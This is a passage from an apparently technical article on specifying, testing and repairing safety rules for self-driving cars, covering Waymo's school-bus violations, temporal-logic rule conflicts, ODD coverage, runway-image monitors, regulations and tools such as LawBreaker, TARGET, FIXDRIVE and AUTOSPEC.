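An incident in Atlanta on 22 September may be the one Waymo lists. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Claims Journal describes an incident in Austin in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

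Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, and Topka (2025) asked Waymo about them on behalf of NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Some of these incidents may not have led to citations, and others may have had different causes that the update did not address.

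The conflict existed before the August release, even if it rarely affected the cars. In the notation used for the crossing rule, the two requirements for a car that has already stopped might look like this, with a deadline of ten seconds as an example:

```
G( bus_signals -> !moving )
G( impeding -> F[0,10] moving )
```

A solver allows `impeding` to become true at any time, however rarely the prediction software reports it. It would therefore also have found the conflict in the older software, in which the signals stay on for more than ten seconds while the car impedes the bus. But someone would first have had to write both behaviours as rules, and Waymo has not disclosed whether they exist in that form.

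The obvious repair is an exception that removes the duty to move while the signals are on:

```
G( (impeding & !bus_signals) -> F[0,10] moving )
```

This still leaves a conflict. If the car starts impeding the bus and the signals come on three seconds later, the duty to move has already begun, and its deadline can pass while the car has to wait. The exception has to cover the whole ten seconds. Here the vertical bar means "or":

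```
G( impeding -> F[0,10]( moving | bus_signals ) )
```

The car must now move within ten seconds unless it is stopped for a school bus with active signals. If the signals turn off and the car is still in the way, the ten seconds start again.

Waymo says its updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus with active signals. This is more robust than only correcting the predictions, because the car should stay put even if a later release makes the same prediction error. The word "appropriately" allows for exceptions, perhaps to make way for an ambulance, but the report lists none. The 2026 recall over freeway work zones also involved cars that prioritized the wrong hazard.

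### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Violations continued after Waymo finished the update. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes the Austin district as counting a 20th citation by 1 December. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports 24 violations by mid-January.

The best-documented later incident had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered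 "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB's account is preliminary.

The car had stopped correctly, and there is no evidence that it moved off to avoid impeding another vehicle. The remote assistant's answer acted as a false exit event for the rule that kept the car waiting. Like a passenger's command in μDrive, a person's answer could cancel a safety rule. The Highway Code also gives people's directions priority over signs, but a police officer at the scene can see the road directly, whereas a remote assistant depends on the car's video and the question the software sends.

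The question was also badly designed because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false. "Are the stop arms out?" would be easier to answer and harder to misunderstand.

Nor should one answer be enough to release the car when its own sensors indicate active signals. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants get 2% of such questions wrong. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

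0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%.

That is far too high for driving past a bus that is picking up children. The car could keep waiting until its own sensors also indicate that the signals are off or, if the bus has not moved after several minutes, ask a second assistant. Waiting unnecessarily for a bus with a broken stop arm would delay traffic but would not endanger a child.

Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA had asked what role remote assistance played and under what criteria it could let a car pass a stopped school bus.

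### Did the remedy work?

The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. By then, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for assessing whether a remedy was adequate (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The query will also examine what caused the incidents. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, and no result had appeared by early December.

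Even if most incidents came after the update, the weekly rate could have fallen, because the update was finished eight weeks after the first known incident and about fifteen school weeks passed between then and the end of March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public. The Austin counts suggest a modest decline at best, with 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next seven weeks, which included the winter holidays. These counts are too small to show whether the update helped.

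Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The company also argues that the recall process does not suit software it improves continuously. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited if no camera records it.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school, which would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and maintained that its software update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

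There is little public evidence for that comparison. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the assistant answered. Human drivers break the law too, but this incident is not enough to calculate how often, because the NTSB does not report how many drivers stopped. A fair comparison needs violations per stopped bus encountered, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on similar roads. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer does not appear to be public.

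The causes of the later incidents matter as much as their number. If many of them resemble the one on 12 January, Waymo may have corrected the order of its two rules but still allowed its cars to pass a bus based on what a remote assistant tells them.

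## Finding the situations that no rule covers

A solver can find conflicts between existing rules, but it cannot find a missing rule unless someone has described the situation the rule should cover. If every rule mentions only pedestrians, a person on a scooter triggers none of them. A rule author can find many such gaps by working through a list of things the car may encounter, but the car still needs a default response for whatever the list leaves out.

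### Listing what the rules should cover

The international standard ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883 provide *taxonomies*, structured lists of conditions for describing an ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into templates that software can check. The taxonomy's main branches are scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as wind and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Each branch divides further, so that lane markings, for example, can be clear, blurred, temporary or missing.

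A rule author can go through the entries and decide whether each one can be handled by ordinary driving, needs a rule or requires ending the trip. Temporary markings would lead to the work-zone rule, while a tram lane might turn out to have no rule. In Skoglund and colleagues' template, the direction of travel has no default value, so the user must choose left or right. Leaving out the defaults for other safety-relevant entries would prevent rule authors from skipping them.

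The ODD also determines whether a car may drive in conditions that nobody listed. A *restrictive* ODD includes only the conditions it names, whereas a *permissive* one includes everything it does not exclude. If nobody thought of hail, a car with a restrictive ODD has to end its trip in a hailstorm, while a car with a permissive one may drive on without a rule for hail. Skoglund and colleagues use the restrictive form, which is the safer choice for a car without a driver.

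*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from hazards instead. It examines a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian, and traces each step towards the collision back to the conditions that affect it. Detecting the pedestrian depends on conditions such as rain, fog and the angle of the sun. Braking depends on whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered in sand or gravel, and someone writing rules who listed only types of weather would miss the gravel.

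### Why single conditions are not enough

The limits of an ODD can depend on combinations of conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine the limits for their parking system. In certain light and visibility, the car is inside its ODD only up to about 44 km/h. But their printed limits contradict each other at 60 km/h without rain, where one line puts the car outside the ODD and the next puts it inside. Engineers should therefore check limits derived from data as carefully as any other rules.

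Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of a single condition, but that the connections between conditions are almost impossible to define beforehand. They build the ODD from recorded situations. Each recording *i* gets a function α*ᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 for an identical situation *x* and falls towards 0 as *x* becomes less similar. The overall score is

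α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)).

If two recordings give a new situation 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give it 0, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which engineers set using recordings they held back. If they also supply situations known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions of nearby recordings until those situations score low enough.

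Christensen and colleagues tested this on artificial data and an aviation example. A car's recordings show which situations it has been in, but not whether it handled them safely, so engineers should include only those it handled well. Low-scoring combinations that the taxonomy allows would then be useful places to look for missing rules.

### Covering a million combinations with eight tests

If a set of rules depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and a parked van, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A computer can work out in seconds which rules apply to each, but simulating every combination for one minute would take a single machine two years. If each condition had five levels, there would be 95 trillion combinations, and just looking up the rules would take three years at a million checks a second.

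*Pairwise coverage* is a much smaller goal, in which every combination of values for any two conditions appears in at least one test. Twenty conditions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), which makes 760 in total. Every test covers 190 of them at once, and eight tests are enough:

1. In the first test, set every condition to "no".
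2. In the other seven tests, set each condition to "yes" exactly four times, choosing a different set of four tests for each condition. There are 35 such sets, more than the 20 needed.

Any two conditions now have eight yeses between them in seven tests, so both must be "yes" in at least one test. Because their sets differ, each is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in the first test.

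Real conditions need more tests because some combinations are impossible, such as heavy rain inside a tunnel. The eight tests also contain ten hazards each on average, so the car's response to one hazard can hide its failure to respond to another. If the car stops for flood water, the test does not show whether it would have slowed for a pedestrian beyond the water. Another 190 tests, each with only two of the hazards, avoid most of this problem and take about three hours at a minute each.

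### What pairwise coverage leaves out

Four tests can cover every pair of values for three conditions and still miss the most dangerous situation:

| Test | Rain | Darkness | Pedestrian behind a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The car never meets a hidden pedestrian on a dark, rainy night. Covering every combination of three conditions would require 9,120 combinations of values instead of 760. This is worth doing at least for the conditions that affect detection and braking, because their effects add up.

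Pairwise coverage also ignores the order of events. In μDrive, the car's speed limit at a crossing depended on whether the rain or the pedestrian came first, so both orders need a test. Treating a condition as yes or no can leave values near its threshold untested. If a rule starts at 60 metres of visibility, a test in thick fog doesn't show how the car behaves at 61 metres. No kind of combination testing can include a condition missing from the list.

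### How much a clean record proves

Passing every test does not show how often a rule will fail on the road. Suppose it fails in a share *p* of encounters, and that encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

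*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The table shows the exact limits, together with the distance a fleet would have to drive if it met the trigger once every 50,000 miles:

| Encounters without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 400,000 miles |
| 20 | 14% | 1 million miles |
| 300 | 1% | 15 million miles |
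| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 million miles |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 billion miles |

The 14% limit on the failure rate from μDrive's 20 clean simulator runs applies only to situations like the ones simulated. One failure in *n* runs would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

A large fleet covers these distances quickly. If the 3,791 cars in Waymo's flood recall each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 15 million miles in 40 days. At one flooded road every 50,000 miles, they would encounter seven or eight flooded roads a day. Even a 1% failure rate would then put a car into the water about every two weeks.

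Flood encounters are also far from independent. If 300 of them came from three storms, they would mainly show how the cars cope with those three storms. Changing the software weakens the evidence too, because the earlier encounters tested a different version. For rare triggers, road mileage alone will seldom be enough, so rule authors need both staged encounters and a cautious default.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

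A default response needs something to trigger it. One possibility is a detector that compares the current camera image with the images used to train the car's perception. Dario and colleagues measured how well this works for a neural network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They compared three monitors:

- **Operating conditions.** Written rules check whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach.
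- **Unfamiliar images.** The monitor measures brightness, colour saturation and two kinds of detail, and rejects images with values that were rare in training.
- **Network activity.** The monitor rejects images for which the network's internal values differ from those it had when it was right.

On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made an error on about 20%. The table gives results per 1,000 images, including how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random:

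| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught, of 202 | Errors caught at random | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 205 | 46 | 41 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar images | 191 | 41 | 39 | 150 |
| Network activity | 106 | 40 | 21 | 66 |
| All three | 408 | 97 | 82 | 311 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half the errors. But the first two did little better than chance. Only the monitor of network activity did clearly better, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

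The picture changes when the images themselves are degraded. Here the monitor of unfamiliar images can act as an event detector:

| Images | Network makes an error | Monitor of unfamiliar images fires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% |
| Strong frosted blur | 41% | 72% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% |

The monitor detected thick fog reliably, although the network still gave correct results on most of the foggy images. It missed medium-strength blur like that of a frosted window, raising an alarm no more often than on ordinary images even though the network's error rate had nearly doubled. A car therefore needs a separate check for a dirty or frosted lens.

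These rates come from synthetic runway images and a small network, so they would differ on a road. Dario and colleagues consider the number of needless rejections too high for safety-critical use.

### An "unknown" event that lowers speed

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If the monitors fired over 41% of a 10-kilometre trip and each alarm stopped the car, it would hardly get anywhere. If they lowered its speed from 50 to 30 km/h instead, the trip would take about 15 minutes instead of 12. Passengers might not like this, but a better detector would reduce the delay, and the rule is easy to write:

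```
rule "Unfamiliar scene"
trigger
  unfamiliar_scene_started
then
  max_speed(30)
until
  unfamiliar_scene_ended
end
```

With hysteresis, the event might start after half a second of unfamiliar images and end only after several seconds of familiar ones. On a motorway, a sudden drop to 30 km/h would be dangerous, so the speed cap should depend on how far the car can see and how fast the traffic behind it is moving.

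The rules need a separate default for unfamiliar objects. The Tempe crash showed that a trigger must include any unidentified object moving towards the car's path, and such a trigger would also cover the person on a scooter.

Neither default helps when the perception system misreads an ordinary-looking scene with high confidence. More than half of the runway network's errors got past all three monitors. The "unknown" event can therefore supplement specific rules but cannot replace them.

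### Legal duties at the edge of the ODD

Some unfamiliar situations are also outside the car's ODD, where the law may require more than slowing down. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which is in force, requires a system to recognise the limits of its ODD and anticipate leaving it. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. This list is not exhaustive, but it does not name ice or standing water. The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD.

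When the system reaches a limit, it must perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless there is a severe failure. At that rate the car needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 96 metres from 100 km/h.

The rule should trigger before the system reaches its limit. Suppose a car is designed for at least 100 metres of visibility, and thickening fog reduces visibility by 10 metres a minute. If the next safe place to stop is three minutes away, the rule has to trigger when visibility falls to 130 metres.

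*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves these duties in place but adds an exception for automated valet parking. If a temporary position error makes the car appear to leave its ODD and the system then confirms that it is still inside, the car may continue at once. That is reasonable in a car park, where the regulation caps speed at 30 km/h, but on a motorway the car should at least slow down while it checks.

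The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a wider framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two parts with different legal status:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU regulation of 2022, amended in 2026 | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force; countries can still object |
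| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but each country must put it into national rules |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary, and under revision |

Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will not take effect if more than one-fifth of the parties object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

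Proposed official guidance indicates what the UN rules require at the edge of the ODD. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) states that a vehicle that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach what the UN calls a "mitigated risk condition", but not how. The vehicle should normally end up stationary with its parking brake on.

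The UN rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a *safety case*, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records this from a UN session). An approval authority could therefore ask how many independent encounters with a rare trigger support a claim about it.

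The US takes part in the global technical regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it, or give notice of why it cannot. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on work zones and driving capabilities, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. States can impose their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

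If every car must end its trip when rainfall passes the same limit, a storm could stop a whole fleet within minutes, leaving some cars in lanes that ambulances need. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different problems. In a storm, for example, a car could first try to finish its trip on high ground, then try to reach a car park, and stop at the roadside only if both fail.

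### Written rules or learned generalisation

People disagree about whether writing more rules is the right way to handle rare situations. Supporters of learned driving argue that nobody can list every situation in advance, and that a network trained on enough driving can respond sensibly to situations that were not in its training data. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. A Japanese paper for the UN's working group, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026, lists flexible responses to traffic among the benefits of end-to-end driving.

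Some evidence supports this view. The runway network was meant for clear daylight, yet thick fog raised its error rate only from 20% to 29%. Improving a network can also help more than adding safeguards. In Janssen and colleagues' simulated tests, a newer network without a fallback crashed less often than an older one with a fallback based partly on traffic rules.

Supporters of written rules reply that learned systems generalise unevenly, and that failures to generalise matter most where data are scarce and mistakes are severe. The same runway network made errors on 39% of images with medium frosted blur and 82% of those with strong noise. According to the Japanese paper, end-to-end systems also make it hard to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident.

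The best evidence for rules in driving comes from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard. It raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points on simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards, where the network's training had prepared it least, but not on familiar versions of the same routes.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because all of it comes from simulation or synthetic images. Written rules also depend on learned perception, so a rule about flood water does nothing if the network misclassifies the water as a wet road. But when a car detects the danger and responds wrongly, as in San Antonio, a rule can correct the response without data from hundreds of floods.

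This favours using both, with the network choosing the path and written rules limiting it where an error would be severe and the requirement is short, such as "Do not enter water of unknown depth". Merging into dense traffic depends on too many small judgements to be covered by a short rule. Dario and colleagues add that engineers can verify rule-based checks of operating conditions, and recommend running these checks before the learned monitors.

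Each added check also adds false alarms. In the runway tests, using all three monitors instead of the network-activity monitor alone caught 57 more errors per 1,000 images but rejected 245 more correct results. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a rule that lowers speed, but would be far too many for one that stops the car.

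## Testing and repairing rules

Engineers can measure how many false alarms a rule causes, how often it fails to trigger when it should, and how late it triggers. The safest approach is to test the rule first on recordings, where a mistake harms nobody, then in simulation, and to let it control a car on the road only after it has done well there.

### From recorded drives to service

Take the rule that caps a car's speed at 30 km/h when a pedestrian is near a crossing in the rain. An engineer could test it in this order:

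1. Replay recorded drives and log when the rule would have started, without letting it act.
2. Simulate approaches to crossings, with the rule now controlling the speed cap.
3. Repeat the simulations with perception errors. For example, hide the pedestrian for half a second, add one who does not exist, or report the rain ten seconds late.
4. Let the rule act in a real car, first on a closed track with dummies and then on public roads with a safety driver.
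5. Release it to part of the fleet and keep watching.

| Stage | Missed and false firings | Delay from event to response | Harm from false firings | Trips not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Compare the log with labelled encounters | Until the rule would have started | Count false firings with a car close behind | Not measurable |
| Simulation | Compare with the simulator's true positions | Until the simulated car slows | Simulated rear-end collisions | Trips that exceed a time limit |
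| Injected errors | Find the error size at which the rule fails | Extra delay from each error | Collisions caused by phantom pedestrians | Cars that wait for a phantom |
| Live test | Review every approach on video | Until the real car slows | Hard braking and close following | Trips the safety driver has to finish |
| Service | Review a random sample of approaches | From the car's logs | Rear-end collisions and blocked lanes | Trips that end early or need remote help |

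To calculate the rate of missed firings, testers need a count of real encounters with pedestrians. They cannot get it from the rule's log, which has no entry when the rule never started. People have to label the encounters from video, perhaps with help from slower software that can also use later frames. For the rate of false firings, testers need the number of approaches with no pedestrian. They should measure the delay from the moment the pedestrian becomes visible, because measuring from the software's event leaves out the time the detector took to confirm the pedestrian.

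A replay cannot show what the rule would have achieved. If the rule would have slowed the car 40 metres before the crossing, the rest of the recording still shows a car that did not slow down and other drivers reacting to it. Simulation solves this problem but usually gives the software perfect perception, so the third stage injects perception errors. These should come in runs, as real errors do, and the engineer should increase them until the rule fails. If the rule tolerates a half-second gap in detection but not a one-second gap, the perception team has a concrete requirement to meet.

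Before releasing the rule, the engineer should also decide which results would lead to withdrawing it. Even a simple fix needs monitoring in service. Waymo's cars, for example, continued to pass stopped school buses after their software update.

### Choosing between two detection thresholds

Suppose a rule makes the car brake hard when it detects a pedestrian in its path, and an engineer has to choose the detector's confidence threshold. At 0.3, the rule misses 1% of pedestrians and fires on 0.5% of empty stretches of road. At 0.6, it misses 3% of pedestrians and fires on 0.05% of empty stretches.

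Assume that a missed pedestrian costs €500,000 on average, allowing for those who get out of the way in time. A needless hard brake costs €500, mostly for discomfort but occasionally for a rear-end collision. If a pedestrian is in the path on a share *p* of stretches, and the rule has a miss rate *m* and a false-firing rate *f*, the expected cost per stretch is

*p* × *m* × 500,000 + (1 − *p*) × *f* × 500.

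For 100,000 stretches, this gives:

| Road | Threshold | Missed pedestrians | Needless hard brakes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy crossings, *p* = 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 495 | €5.2 million |
| Busy crossings, *p* = 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 30 | 50 | €15.0 million |
| Motorway, *p* = 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 500 | €255,000 |
| Motorway, *p* = 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 50 | €40,000 |

The lower threshold is better at the crossings and the higher one on the motorway, although the detector and the costs are the same. On the motorway there is almost never a pedestrian to miss, so nearly every firing is false. The two thresholds cost the same when

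*p* × 0.02 × 500,000 = (1 − *p*) × 0.0045 × 500,

which gives a *p* of about 1 in 4,400. The engineer therefore doesn't need an exact base rate, only enough data to tell which side of that figure a road is on. The answer can change with the time of day, for example outside a school.

The choice of threshold also depends on the action. If a needless hard brake on a motorway costs €5,000, the break-even point rises to about 1 in 450. If the rule only slows the car gently and a false firing costs 50 cents, it falls to about 1 in 4.4 million, and the lower threshold is better even on the motorway. Gentle slowing can therefore start at a lower confidence than hard braking, as with suspected work zones.

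### LawBreaker: searching for ways to break the law

Engineers who write test scenarios by hand tend to test the failures they have already thought of. LawBreaker, which Sun and colleagues published in 2022, searches for others. A person first writes a traffic law as a temporal-logic formula, and the software then works out the different ways of breaking it. Take a requirement to stay at or below 30 km/h in rain or darkness:

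```
G( (raining | dark) -> speed <= 30 )
```

A car can break it in two ways, by driving too fast at some point in the rain or at some point in the dark:

```
F( raining & speed > 30 )
F( dark & speed > 30 )
```

The software looks for a scenario that produces each violation:

1. It creates 20 random scenarios with different weather, times of day, vehicles and pedestrians.
2. It runs Apollo in each one and uses robustness values to measure how close the car came to each violation not yet found.
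3. It keeps the scenarios that came closest, mixes their settings and changes some at random to make 20 new scenarios.
4. It repeats this for 20 generations, which makes 420 simulated drives in all.

Listing the violations separately is useful because opposite faults can break the same law. At yellow lights, Apollo sometimes rushed through when it had room to stop, and sometimes hesitated at the stop line and then crossed on red. A search that ended at the first violation would have found only one of these faults.

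Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules that Sun and colleagues could test, and 173 of the generated scenarios ended in accidents. Apollo 6.0 had 96 accidents, compared with 77 for the older version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to a deep-learning model that made version 6.0 drive more aggressively.

The search did only modestly better than random testing. Across six comparisons, it found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 possible violations, while random testing with the same number of scenarios found 15 to 24. Some of the rest may have been impossible in the scenarios used, but the experiment cannot show how many.

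### TARGET: scenarios from the text of a rule

With LawBreaker, a person still has to translate each law. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 for this step. The model reads a rule from the Texas driver handbook and fills in a short form with the weather, the road, the other road users and what the car should do. It then checks the form against the rule and replaces its own wording with terms from a fixed list. Ordinary software finds a suitable place on a simulator map, puts the vehicles there and runs the scenario.

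GPT-4 translated every element correctly for 71 of 98 rules at the first attempt and for 90 after both checks. The simulator, CARLA, could represent only 54 of the rules, even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks. TARGET produced 217 scenarios from these rules on eight maps.

Some scenarios did not test the intended rule. Students watched 75 of them and unanimously found at least a partial match with the rule's text in only 50. The simulator's poor rendering of wet roads and its wrong lane markings explained some of the mismatches.

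Deng and colleagues ran four driving systems through the scenarios and counted about 700 problems:

| Driving system | Trips not finished in 60 seconds | Collisions | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | 70 | 2 | 69 |
| Auto | 45 | 14 | 104 |
| MMFN | 23 | 70 | 119 |
| Autoware | 27 | 112 | 95 |

LAV had the fewest collisions and rule violations, but it often stopped at empty junctions or stayed stopped after a pedestrian had crossed. A rule's test results should therefore include unfinished trips. Perception can also strongly affect the number of collisions. Auto received the true positions of other road users from the simulator, whereas Autoware had to detect them and apparently often missed stationary or slow vehicles. The two systems differ in other ways too, so perception may not explain the whole gap in collisions.

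### What followed

These results are for software that is now several versions old, but researchers have developed both ideas further. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine them in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*. A language model turns each law into a description of where and when a car would break it, and a genetic search steers Apollo towards that place. Searches for laws with similar scenarios share their most promising candidates.

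With three hours of computing time, Liu and colleagues' tool made Apollo 7.0 break all ten of the Chinese and American laws they chose. VioHawk, an earlier tool, made it break nine, and LawBreaker two. The new tool took 5.1 minutes per law on average, while VioHawk took 9.0 for the laws it got Apollo to break. But Liu and colleagues time each law from the moment the search triggered a violation of the previous one, so work that helps break several laws is counted only once. Without sharing work between laws, their tool took 8.6 minutes per law and made Apollo break nine.

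Other papers take their scenarios or requirements from different sources. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) rebuilds 100 real American crashes and uses California's traffic rules as pass-or-fail checks. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft the formulas as well. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements from Chinese law for 5,897 scenarios and describes an onboard monitor that checks compliance during road tests.

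The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises scenario generators of this kind for often concentrating on rare cases and neglecting common driving. Such a generator may therefore find cases where a rule fails to fire when it should, but reveal little about when it fires unnecessarily on an ordinary trip.

### FIXDRIVE: from a recorded violation to a new rule

Once a test has found a violation, someone has to write a rule that prevents it. FIXDRIVE, which Sun and colleagues built for Apollo 9.0 in 2025, uses a language model to write that rule in μDrive:

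1. The software converts a recorded drive into a series of scenes and calculates a robustness value for the broken requirement.
2. It finds the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, when the value first fell to a chosen threshold.
3. It takes a picture of Apollo's display at each moment, showing the positions, speeds and predicted paths of nearby road users.
4. It sends both pictures to GPT-4 Turbo with the weather, the text of the broken rule, the time between the pictures and Apollo's default settings.
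5. The model writes one or more μDrive rules, in a fixed format that prevents syntax errors.
6. The researchers replay the scenario with the new rules and keep them only if the car commits no violation.

They generated 20 repairs for each of eight scenarios, and repeated the test with written descriptions in place of the pictures:

| What Apollo did wrong | Repairs that worked, with pictures | Repairs that worked, text only |
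|---|---|---|
| Failed to yield to traffic going straight on | 30% | 5% |
| Failed to yield when turning left at a stop sign | 50% | 0% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 45% | 5% |
| Entered a junction on red | 100% | 15% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 0% |
| Exceeded 30 km/h in bad weather | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandled a congested junction | 50% | 20% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% | 0% |

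Text was enough for the speeding case, which depends on one number. The pictures raised the success rate in every other case, most of all for entering a junction on a red light.

Each query cost about $0.08, and the analysis took between 3.5 and 12 minutes per violation. A working repair costs more when most attempts fail, but even at a success rate of 15% it is cheap compared with an engineer's time. At that rate, it takes nearly seven queries on average, or about $0.53, plus a simulation to test each attempt.

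The number of scenarios FIXDRIVE could repair also depended on the near-miss threshold. With a threshold of 15, it found a repair for all eight scenarios within ten attempts. With a threshold of 1, it repaired four, because the near miss it identified came too late to show the cause. With 20 or more, it repaired six. In one of the failures, the near miss came before the car had begun the turn that caused the problem. Sun and colleagues chose 15 using these same eight scenarios, so another set might need a different value.

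### AUTOSPEC: revising rules from labelled examples

FIXDRIVE adds rules after single incidents. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, instead revise an existing rule using many recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their rules restrict AI agents that run computer code and simulated household robots, but the method would also suit a driving rule. It repeats four steps:

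1. It applies the current rule to every run and collects the missed firings and the false firings.
2. A logic-learning program looks for the smallest combination of known conditions that holds in the missed cases but not in the false alarms.
3. The software uses these conditions to propose edits. It can add a condition or an exception to cut false firings, or remove a condition or add a second rule to catch missed cases.
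4. It tests each proposal on the labelled runs and keeps the best one, stopping when nothing improves the score.

In one AUTOSPEC example, a rule blocks every program that makes a network call. It wrongly stops nine safe programs that install software packages, so AUTOSPEC adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a program that sends stolen passwords to an outside computer by an indirect route, so AUTOSPEC adds a second rule for programs that both read credentials and contact an outside computer.

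The score is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe runs caught:

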